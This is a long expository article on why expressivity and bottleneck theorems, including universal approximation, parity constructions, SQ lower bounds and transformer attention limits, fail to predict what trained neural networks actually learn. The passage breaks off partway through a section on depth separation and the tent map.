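# Why Expressivity and Bottleneck Theorems May Not Predict Trained Neural Networks

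## What universal approximation theorems prove and what they leave out

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the outputs match a set of examples. Expressivity theorems describe which functions a network of a given form can compute under some setting of its numbers. Bottleneck theorems state limits on how much information can pass through a narrow part of a network. People often use both kinds to predict what a trained network will do, even though networks in use rarely meet all of the theorems' assumptions. The gap between what these theorems prove and what people take them to predict is already clear in the best-known one, the universal approximation theorem.

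### Networks and training

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix A, adds a list b, and applies a fixed curve σ, the activation function, to every entry of the result:

σ(A h + b)

The entries of A and b are the network's weights. A unit is one entry of a layer's output, together with the weights that produce it. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Without σ, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one. Early theorems mostly assumed that σ was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice today is the ReLU, max(0, t), which makes the whole network piecewise linear.

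Training usually starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on each example, and C(w) stands for the average loss under weights w. Gradient descent repeats a small step in the direction that lowers C fastest:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∂C/∂w

Here η sets the step size. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* compares this rule with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from one random example at a time and so needs far less computation per step. Practical training uses small batches of examples and refinements of the same rule.

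Universal approximation theorems address only whether suitable weights exist, which is a separate question from whether training finds them. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) distinguishes the two as expressivity and learnability. A network's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute with some setting of its weights. A function is learnable if training with a feasible amount of data and computation finds weights that compute it.

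### The theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of N units:

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of finitely many sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube to within any tolerance ε > 0 at every point. The result holds for any continuous sigmoid σ. The theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

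In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached a similar result for every "squashing" function, including discontinuous ones, and for a much larger class of target functions. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, then showed that any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation is enough, and concluded that universality comes from the layered architecture and not from the choice of activation. The ReLU is unbounded, but the difference max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is a bounded ramp from 0 to 1, so Hornik's theorem also covers ReLU networks if the units are taken in pairs. Polynomial activations are an exception because one hidden layer of degree-d polynomial units can only produce polynomials of degree d or less, however wide it is.

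Cybenko's proof starts by assuming, for contradiction, that the sums cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily closely. By a standard theorem of functional analysis, there is then a nonzero weighting of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, under which every unit averages to zero. As a unit's input weights are scaled up, its S-curve approaches a step that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The weighting must therefore give a total of zero to every piece that a plane can cut off, and a Fourier argument shows that only the zero weighting does so. The proof doesn't show how to find the network's weights or how many units it needs.

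### Building a function from bumps

A more concrete argument gives both. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, writes down a bump made of ReLUs:

p(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁ − a₁| − … − |x_d − a_d|)

The bump peaks at 1 at the point a and falls to zero around it. Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, since |x − a| = max(0, x − a) + max(0, a − x), so the bump takes 2d hidden units plus one more to combine them.

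A bump with a flat top is easier to use for covering a cube. We first cut the cube into small cells. For each cell and each input coordinate, two ReLUs can form a penalty that is zero while the coordinate lies well between the cell's two walls and climbs steeply to 1 as it reaches either wall. The unit max(0, 1 − sum of penalties) then outputs 1 inside the cell and 0 outside it, with a thin sloping strip along the walls. The network multiplies each cell's bump by the value of f at some point in the cell and adds the results. Inside a cell, the error is at most the amount f varies within that cell, and because f is continuous, we can make this as small as we like by using smaller cells. The error can be larger in the strips, but larger weights make the strips thinner, and blending neighbouring bumps more smoothly removes the problem. This construction needs two hidden layers, one more than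 Cybenko's.

The size of the network depends on how small the cells must be. Suppose f has ten inputs and slope at most 1, meaning that its output never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. Cells of side 0.1 then guarantee accuracy to within 0.1. With ten cells along each of ten edges, the grid has 10¹⁰ cells. Cells share wall detectors, so only 200 of those are needed, but the next layer needs a separate unit for every cell, each with its own height. If the heights come from data, every cell needs at least one example. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the same grid would have 10³⁰⁷² cells.

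Taking the heights at the exact centres of the cells allows cells of side 0.2 and reduces the count to about 10⁷, but each additional input still multiplies the count by five. Cybenko suspected that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms".

A counting argument shows that approximating every function of slope at most 1 can require a very large network. Dividing the ten-dimensional unit cube into four cells per edge gives about a million cells, and each can hold a pointed bump of height 0.125, facing either up or down. Any two different arrangements of bumps differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no single network comes within 0.1 of both. A network whose weights can be set to fit any of the arrangements this closely therefore needs at least a million bits of weights, and four times as many for each extra input. This bound applies to the hardest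 functions in a very large class. A particular target, such as the function that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, may have structure that permits a far smaller network, and for some functions a deep network needs vastly fewer units than a shallow one. Universal approximation theorems don't identify which targets these are.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet split the error of a trained predictor, beyond what the best conceivable predictor would also make, into three parts:

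excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is how far the best function the network can compute falls short of the target function. Estimation error arises because training minimises the error on a finite sample, and the function with the lowest error on that sample need not be the best on new data. Optimisation error is the additional error from stopping at weights that do not minimise the error on the sample.

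The universal approximation theorem bounds only approximation error, and only for a wide enough network. Widening the network to reduce that error can increase estimation error. For families that are linear in their d adjustable weights, Bottou and Bousquet quote a standard bound on estimation error that grows like √(d/n), where n is the number of examples. The bump network is such a family when only its heights are adjustable, with d equal to ten billion, so the bound guarantees nothing until there are more examples than cells. The theorem also leaves out optimisation error. Borsoi and colleagues note that learning even a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard in the size of the network, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. Training that succeeds in practice must therefore depend on cases that are easier than the worst case.

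The three parts also interact. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis of convex problems, SGD is among the worst methods for minimising training error precisely. But when computing time is limited, it reaches a given error on new data soonest because it processes more examples.

Hornik and colleagues drew two conclusions from their theorem in 1989. The first was that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. This is sound if "inadequate learning" includes both estimation and optimisation error, which account for most of the difficulty. The second was that the successes of networks reflect their universal approximation capabilities rather than luck. This does not follow, because Fourier series are also universal approximators on the same cube, as Cybenko pointed out, and so is a lookup table with enough cells.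 A property that neural networks share with lookup tables cannot explain why networks do better. The vocabulary of the time made this mistake easy to make. Hornik wrote in his 1991 abstract that networks can "learn" continuous mappings, when the theorem proves that they can approximate them.

### Networks that memorise noise

For a long time, the standard explanation for good performance on new data was limited capacity. A network that was too small to fit arbitrary labels, or was constrained during training, could fit the data only by finding a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* using CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

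The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the results in per cent were:

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
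| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Random guessing among ten categories gives 10 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones.

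Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples in d dimensions. They project the examples onto a line along which no two coincide, which takes d weights, and place one ReLU threshold just before each example. The first unit sets the output on the first example. The second unit is zero there, so its output weight can correct the second example without changing the first, and each later unit works the same way. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, the construction needs about 103,000 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.65 million.

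Weights that memorise the training set exist, and in this case SGD found such weights. But expressivity does not explain the test accuracies. The same Inception network, with the same set of computable functions, scored 85.75 per cent when trained on true labels and 9.78 per cent when trained on random ones. The ability to fit the training set also cannot explain why Inception beat the fully connected network by 33 points on true labels, since both fitted it completely. Adding random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy modestly, from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

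Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the family of functions SGD can reach is not simple in the sense of classical learning theory. If it were, training would have failed on the random labels in the experiment. The capacity explanation therefore can't be defended by saying that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of what a network can compute. This doesn't make classical theory false, because its guarantees apply only to simple families. Those guarantees also hold for every possible distribution of data at once, so a rich family may still do well on the particular data that people care about.

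Many researchers now look to the training procedure to explain why trained networks predict well on new data. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, SGD seems to reach some more often than others, and for linear models it provably finds the one with the smallest norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling such solutions "simple" does not show that they predict well. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data, although classical theorems do this for the simplicity of a whole family of functions. As of August 2026, no proof connected SGD's tendency toward certain solutions to good prediction.

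### Possibility and impossibility

Impossibility and possibility theorems about expressivity have very different implications for trained networks. An impossibility theorem proves that no choice of weights lets a given kind of network compute a certain function. Training only chooses weights, so no amount of data or training can overcome this limit in a network that meets the theorem's assumptions. A possibility theorem proves that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them. But training follows one path through an enormous space of weights, and may never come near the constructed ones.

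If a trained network computes a function, the function is within the network's expressivity. A failure to learn the function doesn't show that the network can't express it, because there may be suitable weights that training did not find.

An impossibility theorem applies only to networks that meet its assumptions, so anyone using one has to check whether the network in question has something the theorem leaves out. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that simple perceptrons, which have no trainable hidden layer, can represent only a narrow range of functions. The result holds for every such perceptron, whatever the training method, but it does not apply to networks with a trainable hidden layer. Similarly, in Hornik's remark on polynomial activations, a single hidden layer of quadratic units can never compute a cubic, but adding a second hidden layer removes this limit.

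The same few idealisations, assumptions made so that a theorem can be proved, recur throughout the literature:

- Hand-set weights: the proof constructs the weights, and training plays no part.
- Exact numbers: weights and intermediate results have infinitely many digits. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number α, yet, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, their capacity is infinite. The labels of arbitrarily many points can hide in the digits of α, and a 16-bit number has no room for them.
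- Unbounded width or weight size: the universal approximation theorem allows both, and the bump construction uses both.
- A known data distribution: the inputs are, for instance, uniformly random strings of bits, which photographs and sentences are not.
- Omitted components: the theorist drops parts that real networks have, such as skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

These assumptions can bias results in different directions. Hand-set weights, unlimited precision and unlimited width make a network look more capable than it is, so a possibility result that needs them may overstate what a trained network can do. An impossibility result is stronger if it holds even with unlimited width or arbitrary weights. Omitting a component can make a network look less capable than it is, so an impossibility result that depends on the omission may not hold for the full network. A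 convenient data distribution can make a network look either more or less capable than it is.

### A network that imitates any learner

The gap between the weights that exist and the weights that training finds may be a defect of particular networks rather than a limit of gradient descent itself. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a strong version of this claim. Suppose a yes-or-no function of n bits is drawn from a known distribution of functions, and some algorithm learns it with accuracy 1/2 + ε, using time, memory and examples that grow only polynomially with n. Then one can construct, in polynomial time, a network of polynomial size that SGD trains to at least the same accuracy on a polynomial number of examples, even with a certain amount of noise in the training. Because the theorem is about learnability, the objection that good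 weights may exist but never be found does not apply to it.

The theorem relies on a specially built network, which *On the non-universality of deep learning*, by Abbe and Boix-Adserà, describes as an assembly of memory and computation modules, with carefully assigned initial weights, that emulates the learning algorithm in question. The designer must therefore know an algorithm that learns the task and build it in before training begins. The weights are still set by hand, but as the starting point of training rather than its result. The theorem refutes the blanket claim that SGD is too weak to learn what other methods can, but it gives no reason to expect SGD to do as well from a random initialization.

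Abbe and Boix-Adserà also proved that ordinary networks are not universal, using a symmetry argument. In a fully connected network, every unit of a layer receives every output of the previous one. The first-layer weights are usually drawn independently from one distribution, so before training nothing distinguishes one input from another. If the inputs are shuffled the same way in every example, training yields the same networks with the same probabilities, except that their inputs are shuffled too. A network that learns f must therefore be equally good at learning every shuffled version of f. Some functions have shuffled versions so diverse that no single function correlates with more than a small fraction of them. The gradient, which is an average over the data, is then almost the same whichever version is the target, so it provides almost no information about which direction to move the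 weights.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure this diversity by alignment, the largest average squared correlation that any single function can have with all the shuffled versions of the target. They study noisy gradient descent, in which added random noise limits the precision of every step. If the alignment is tiny, noisy gradient descent is very unlikely to do noticeably better than a trivial guess unless the number, size or precision of its steps is enormous.

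Suppose the target is a function of d inputs that each equal +1 or −1. Fully connected networks with symmetric random starting weights can efficiently do better than the trivial guess only if the target correlates noticeably with a product of a few of the inputs, or of nearly all of them. They cannot do so when the target is a product of half the inputs, which is a parity function. Using more than two layers does not help.

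For SGD on individual examples, Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the function that adds up the d inputs and takes the remainder on division by 8. The sum takes only d + 1 different values, so a network with a single hidden layer of about d ReLUs, each receiving that sum, can compute the function exactly. But if learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe, a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn the function in polynomial time from examples with noisy answers. Flipping the signs of some inputs makes no difference to such a network at the start, so if it could learn the function, it could also learn it with an unknown set of signs flipped, which is as hard as the cryptographic problem. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that an architecture that already computed the remainder before training would have no error to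 remove.

These impossibility results about training also depend on their assumptions. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have the shuffling symmetry across text positions only if they lack positional embeddings, the added signals that mark where each piece of text is. The proof also assumes that the network starts from independent random weights, so it does not cover what a network can learn after training on other data.

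## Parity: a function networks can represent but seldom learn

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number, so the parity of 1011 is 1. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a network must use every bit of its input to compute parity. Parity is the standard example of a function that is easy to express but hard to learn. A very small network can compute it, but ordinary training often fails to find that network.

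### A network that computes parity

For four bits, let s be their sum. A hidden layer of four ReLUs, each with a different threshold, is enough:

output = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3)

| Number of 1s (s) | max(0, s) | max(0, s − 1) | max(0, s − 2) | max(0, s − 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
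| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output zigzags between 0 and 1 as s grows. Each additional bit needs one more unit, with output weights alternating between +2 and −2. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026) prove in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* that N ReLU units in one hidden layer suffice for N bits.

This possibility result relies on only one idealisation, that someone sets the weights by hand. The weights are small whole numbers, the width equals the number of bits, and output errors below 0.5 are harmless.

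### Three learning problems

Researchers use the word "parity" for three learning problems of very different difficulty. In full parity, the target is the parity of all n bits, so there is only one target. In subset parity, the target is the parity of the bits in an unknown subset S. With n = 30, there are 2³⁰ possible targets, or about a billion. In sparse parity, the learner also knows that S contains exactly k bits, where k is small. With n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible targets, and for fixed k the number grows like n^k.

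Each example of a subset parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and slightly more than n random examples usually determine S, so a shortage of data does not explain the difficulty. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds S quickly. Gradient descent has a harder time because it works by small improvements, and there are almost none to make when learning parity.

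### Why the gradient carries so little information

If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the parity of the bits in S is their product, χ_S(x). When we multiply two different parities, χ_S and χ_T, the bits they share cancel, since each one squared is 1. If the inputs are uniformly random, the product of the remaining bits is +1 exactly as often as −1. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, even if S and T differ by a single bit. Barak, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that a learner that guesses a subset gets no feedback about which of its bits are right until the whole subset is right.

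The same fact limits the gradient. Let f be the network's output and g its derivative with respect to one weight w. For squared error,

∂C/∂w = 2 E[f g] − 2 E[χ_S g]

where E is the average over inputs. Only the second term depends on the target. Because the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with g add up to the average of g²:

Σ_S E[χ_S g]² = E[g²]

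If E[g²] is at most 1, the average of these 2ⁿ squares is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For 30 bits, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 0.00003. An average over B random examples has an error of about 1/√B, so detecting a signal that small takes around a billion examples, as many as there are possible strings. The whole gradient may be large, but it is almost the same for every target parity. For sparse parity with k = 3, the corresponding sum has only 4,060 terms, so the typical correlation can be as high as 0.016, and a few thousand examples are enough to detect it.

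### Learners that see only averages

The statistical query (SQ) model turns this argument into an impossibility theorem. An SQ learner submits a function q(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) explain in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that statistical queries can approximate every component of a gradient. Limits on SQ learners therefore also apply to gradient descent with limited-precision gradients, whatever the architecture.

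By the sum of squares above, a single query can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For every other target, the reply may be the value that random labels would give. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² targets, so the learner needs roughly τ² times as many queries as there are possible targets. For subset parity on 60 bits with a tolerance of 0.01, that is more than 10¹⁴ queries. For sparse parity at a fixed tolerance, the number of queries grows at least like n^k, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify S.

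The theorem assumes that the learner receives only averages. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on single examples is not a statistical-query (SQ) learner, which is why Abbe and Sandon's specially built network can learn parities. Goel and colleagues note that an unconditional proof that SGD fails would prove P ≠ NP, because SGD can simulate any efficient learner.

Goel and colleagues extended the hardness result from bit strings to a more natural setting, where the inputs are Gaussian and the targets are small networks. Each target depends on k unknown inputs and has m = 2^k hidden units, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs on those inputs. A unit's input weights are its sign pattern scaled to length 1, and its output weight is the product of the signs.

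Flipping the sign of a relevant input flips the sign of the target, because the flip swaps paired units with opposite output weights, while flipping an irrelevant input leaves the target unchanged. If two targets depend on different sets of k inputs, some input matters to only one of them. Flipping that input's sign reverses the sign of the targets' product without changing the Gaussian input distribution, so the two targets are uncorrelated, as two different parities are.

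Gradient descent on squared error therefore needs at least n raised to a power proportional to log m steps, where n is the number of inputs. This grows faster than any polynomial in n if m grows with n. A network with m units computes the target exactly, so the only obstacle is learning it. The theorem concerns the hardest networks of this size. Other researchers have proved that gradient descent succeeds when, for instance, the hidden units' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular.

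### The role of the starting weights

This counting doesn't apply to full parity, because there is only one possible target and an SQ learner needs no queries. Whether a neural network learns full parity depends on its starting weights.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, introduced a measure of how well a network's random starting weights w₀ suit a target f:

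initial alignment = max over units v of E_w₀[ (E_x[f(x) v(x)])² ]

This is the squared correlation between the target and a unit's output before training, averaged over random starting weights, for the unit where that average is highest. Anyone with labelled examples can estimate it without knowing the target's formula, whereas Abbe and Boix-Adserà's alignment measure requires shuffled versions of the target.

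The 2022 theorem covers fully connected networks of polynomial size with independent, identically distributed starting weights. It applies when f's initial alignment with a standard unit, such as a ReLU with Gaussian weights, shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. If enough irrelevant inputs are then added to f, noisy gradient descent cannot achieve even weak approximation, a prediction slightly better than the best trivial guess, in polynomially many steps. The irrelevant inputs are necessary because the proof relies on shuffling the inputs to change which subset the parity depends on, and shuffling leaves full parity unchanged. Abbe and colleagues only conjectured that the result holds for full parity.

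Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights does no better than guessing at full parity (the parity of all the input bits) after any polynomial number of noisy gradient descent steps. This result uses the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the output and the correct answer. If every hidden weight instead starts at +1 or −1 at random, a wide enough network learns full parity perfectly. In one version of the proof, a single step on the output weights is enough.

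Initial weights of ±1 help a network learn parity because each unit's input, u = w·x, gives the number of places where w and x differ, which is (n − u)/2. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of x, up to a sign fixed for each unit. With Gaussian weights, the sum has no such pattern. If Gaussian noise is added to the ±1 weights, the network still learns when the noise's standard deviation is at most of order 1/n, but fails when it is a large enough constant. The network can compute the same set of functions in every case, so expressivity cannot explain the difference.

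### Trials on up to 17 bits

Peri and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 16 units on full parity, for every length from 1 to 17 bits. The training set contained all 2^N strings of N bits, which removes estimation error. For lengths up to the width, their theorem also rules out approximation error, so any mistakes must be optimisation error. Neither network learned every length it could express, though extra units helped.

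The training runs were short, with three runs per length and at most 5,000 passes through the data in each. For lengths up to 15 bits, each pass made only one weight update. Training also stopped if the loss had not improved for 100 or 20N passes, whichever was longer. The loss on parity can stay flat for a long time before it drops, so some of these runs might have succeeded with more time.

The same researchers also trained networks that multiply pairs of inputs and have no activation function. With one hidden layer, such a network can only produce polynomials of degree four or less, however wide it is, while the parity of N bits is a product of N inputs. The trained networks, which had 128 hidden units, reached perfect accuracy up to their degree limit and dropped to chance beyond it. The limit on what these networks can represent predicted where they would fail, but the proof that ReLU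 networks can represent parity did not predict when they would learn it.

### Sparse parities are learnable

Barak and colleagues tested sparse parity on inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, with subsets of k = 2, 3 and 4 bits. They trained 15 kinds of network, including ordinary ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, on fresh random examples in batches of 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy on test samples within 100,000 steps in at least 20 per cent of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best that the SQ bound allows, though the growth became steeper for larger n.

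In most runs the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights made steady progress during the flat period. A random search could produce a similar error curve, but some runs would then succeed early by luck, and none did in a million trials. Their explanation starts from a single ReLU whose weights are all 1. The majority function outputs the more common sign among its input bits. The gradient for a weight on a relevant bit depends on how strongly this function correlates with a product of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, the product has k + 1 bits and the correlation is weaker. With k = 2 and n = 31, the gradient on a relevant weight is 29 times as large as on an irrelevant one. Both gradients are small, but averaging over enough examples reveals the difference, and training then amplifies it.

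These experiments also show the limits of a common theoretical shortcut. If a network is extremely wide and its weights have a suitable scale, each weight barely moves during training. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀)·∇f(x; w₀)

In the infinite-width kernel limit, also called the neural tangent kernel, the entries of ∇f(x; w₀) act as fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts the coefficients that combine them. This makes training mathematically tractable, but the network cannot learn new features.

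Fixed features work poorly on parity because no small set of them can be useful for every one of the uncorrelated targets. Barak and colleagues state a theorem for D features, where the feature vector has length at most 1 on every input and the vector of output weights has length at most R. If DR² is much smaller than the number of subsets of size k, then for at least one subset, the best combination of features achieves a standard loss barely lower than that of always outputting zero. The number of features or the size of their weights must therefore grow with n^k. In the experiments, ten ReLU units were enough at every input length, because training changed what the units responded to. Unlimited width therefore makes a network look less capable than a real one in this limit, although it usually makes a network look more capable.

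### Attention and its limits

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in a sequence of symbols. Its distinctive operation is attention, which moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head computes a score a_ij for every position j from the vectors at i and j. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average:

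weight_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_m exp(a_im)

output_i = Σ_j weight_ij v_j

Here v_j is a linear function of the vector at j. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. This form of attention is called soft attention, and it is the kind people train. In hard attention, a theoretical simplification, each head takes the vector from the single position with the highest score.

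Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads computes parity at all lengths. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits to values that attract the heads' attention, so that each first-layer head depends on only a bounded number of the other bits. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that the output depends on a bounded number of bits, however long the string is. In a long string, most of the unfixed bits therefore have no effect on the output, although flipping any one of them changes the parity.

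For soft attention, Hahn proved a weaker result. If the attention scores are bounded, every attention weight is at most a constant divided by the string length n, so changing one symbol changes the attention average at any other position by order 1/n. Hahn showed that the final output also changes by only order 1/n, with a constant that depends on the network's parameters. As strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings must therefore move closer together, so the transformer may still get every answer right but with less and less confidence.

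Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that does get every answer right. It has two layers of two heads:

- A head in the first layer gives equal weight to all positions and so computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
- Each position i also has the number i/n in its positional encoding. Three ReLUs compare the two numbers and produce 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else.
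- In the second layer, one head puts more weight on odd positions and the other puts more on even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For even n, this difference has size 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004, which 16-bit arithmetic rounds to 0.5. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found perfect accuracy.

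Adding layer normalisation, which divides each vector by √(variance + ε), can also make the network confident. With ε = 0, it can magnify an arbitrarily small difference to full size, so Hahn's bound no longer applies. Implementations use a small positive ε for numerical stability, which makes the bound apply again.

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings. They tried many settings, but none of the transformers learned parity. Starting from the hand-built solution, they also varied the one weight that computes k/n. The loss oscillated so rapidly near the weight's correct value that gradient descent would struggle to return to that value after even a small change.

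Later work removed most of the construction's unusual features. The encoding i/n depends on the length of the string, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction without this dependence. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer version with soft attention, no layer normalisation and encodings of moderate size. This version works even when each position has access only to earlier ones, as in language models. The paper also proves that one layer is never enough. Unrealistic components are therefore no longer a good explanation for the gap between the constructions and the failed training runs.

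### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

The proof for one-layer transformers uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all inputs. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity, about √n for majority, and 1 for FIRST, the function that returns the first bit. Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, which is slower than the growth parity requires.

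Deeper transformers can compute highly sensitive functions, but Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that such solutions are fragile. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights change slightly at random. If a transformer computes parity with outputs of ±1, and its vectors are large compared with the number of layers, then however small the weight changes are, its sharpness is at least about 1 on long enough strings. A correct output changing to zero would give the same squared change. Functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly than the string length have no such lower bound.

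The fragility comes from layer normalisation. Each bit has an influence of only order 1/n, so a transformer needs large weights or strong magnification for every bit to affect the output, and this need grows with string length. Layer normalisation magnifies strongly only when its input vectors have almost no variance. A small random change to the weights gives these vectors some variance, which removes the magnification and most of the sensitivity. A solution to parity is therefore an isolated point in weight space.

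Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on parity, majority, FIRST and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, with a separate model for each length and ten random starts for each. In the runs that succeeded, sharpness for parity rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and was close to the theoretical value of 1 at around 30 bits. For majority it rose by about 0.002 per bit, and for FIRST by less than 0.0001.

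In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same time. So transformers sometimes learn full parity at a fixed, moderate length. Hahn and Rofin discarded failed runs, so the sharpness results do not show how often training succeeds.

Hahn and Rofin also tested whether training favors less sensitive functions. They trained transformers on part of the truth table of random 10-bit functions, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs. The transformers then filled in the rest of each table, and the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones. New transformers trained on these completed tables had flatter minima than transformers trained on the true functions.

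### Which explanation fits the failures

Chiang and Cholak constructed a soft-attention transformer that computes parity exactly, so Hahn's theorem about hard attention does not explain why trained soft-attention transformers fail on it. The 1/n bound applies to soft attention, but it applies equally to FIRST, which transformers learn much more easily. The bound does explain one failure on FIRST. Chiang and Cholak found that models trained on strings of 10 bits were hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000, because the weight on the first position became too diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this. According to Hahn and Rofin's theory, the same change in the first layer does not help with parity.

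Sharp minima best explain why transformers fail to extend parity to longer strings. Even slight errors in the trained weights cause severe errors in the output once the string is long enough. The theory also correctly predicts low sharpness when a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit. Each step then has low sensitivity because it depends on only two bits, the last result and the next input. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way and found low sharpness even at about 300 bits. Recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time and update an internal state, also learn parity and generalise to longer strings.

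However, Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the solutions, not the path training takes, so it does not prove that training will fail at any particular length. The lack of gradient information better explains runs that never start to improve. That argument is rigorous for unknown subsets and for two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for transformers trained on full parity, although the long plateau and sudden drop in Hahn and Rofin's successful runs are what a very weak initial signal would produce.

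## Depth separation: functions that need deep networks

A depth separation theorem identifies a function that a small deep network can compute but that any shallower network needs exponentially many units to approximate. Researchers often use these theorems to explain why deep networks outperform shallow ones. The theorems are about expressivity, so this explanation works only if training finds such functions. Gradient descent provably fails to learn some of the best-known examples, but it succeeds on others, where the extra layers help.

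Theorists usually count the output as a layer, so a "two-layer" network has one hidden layer and a "three-layer" network has two.

### Folding a line with the tent map

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built a separating function out of the tent map. For x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs can compute it:

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2)

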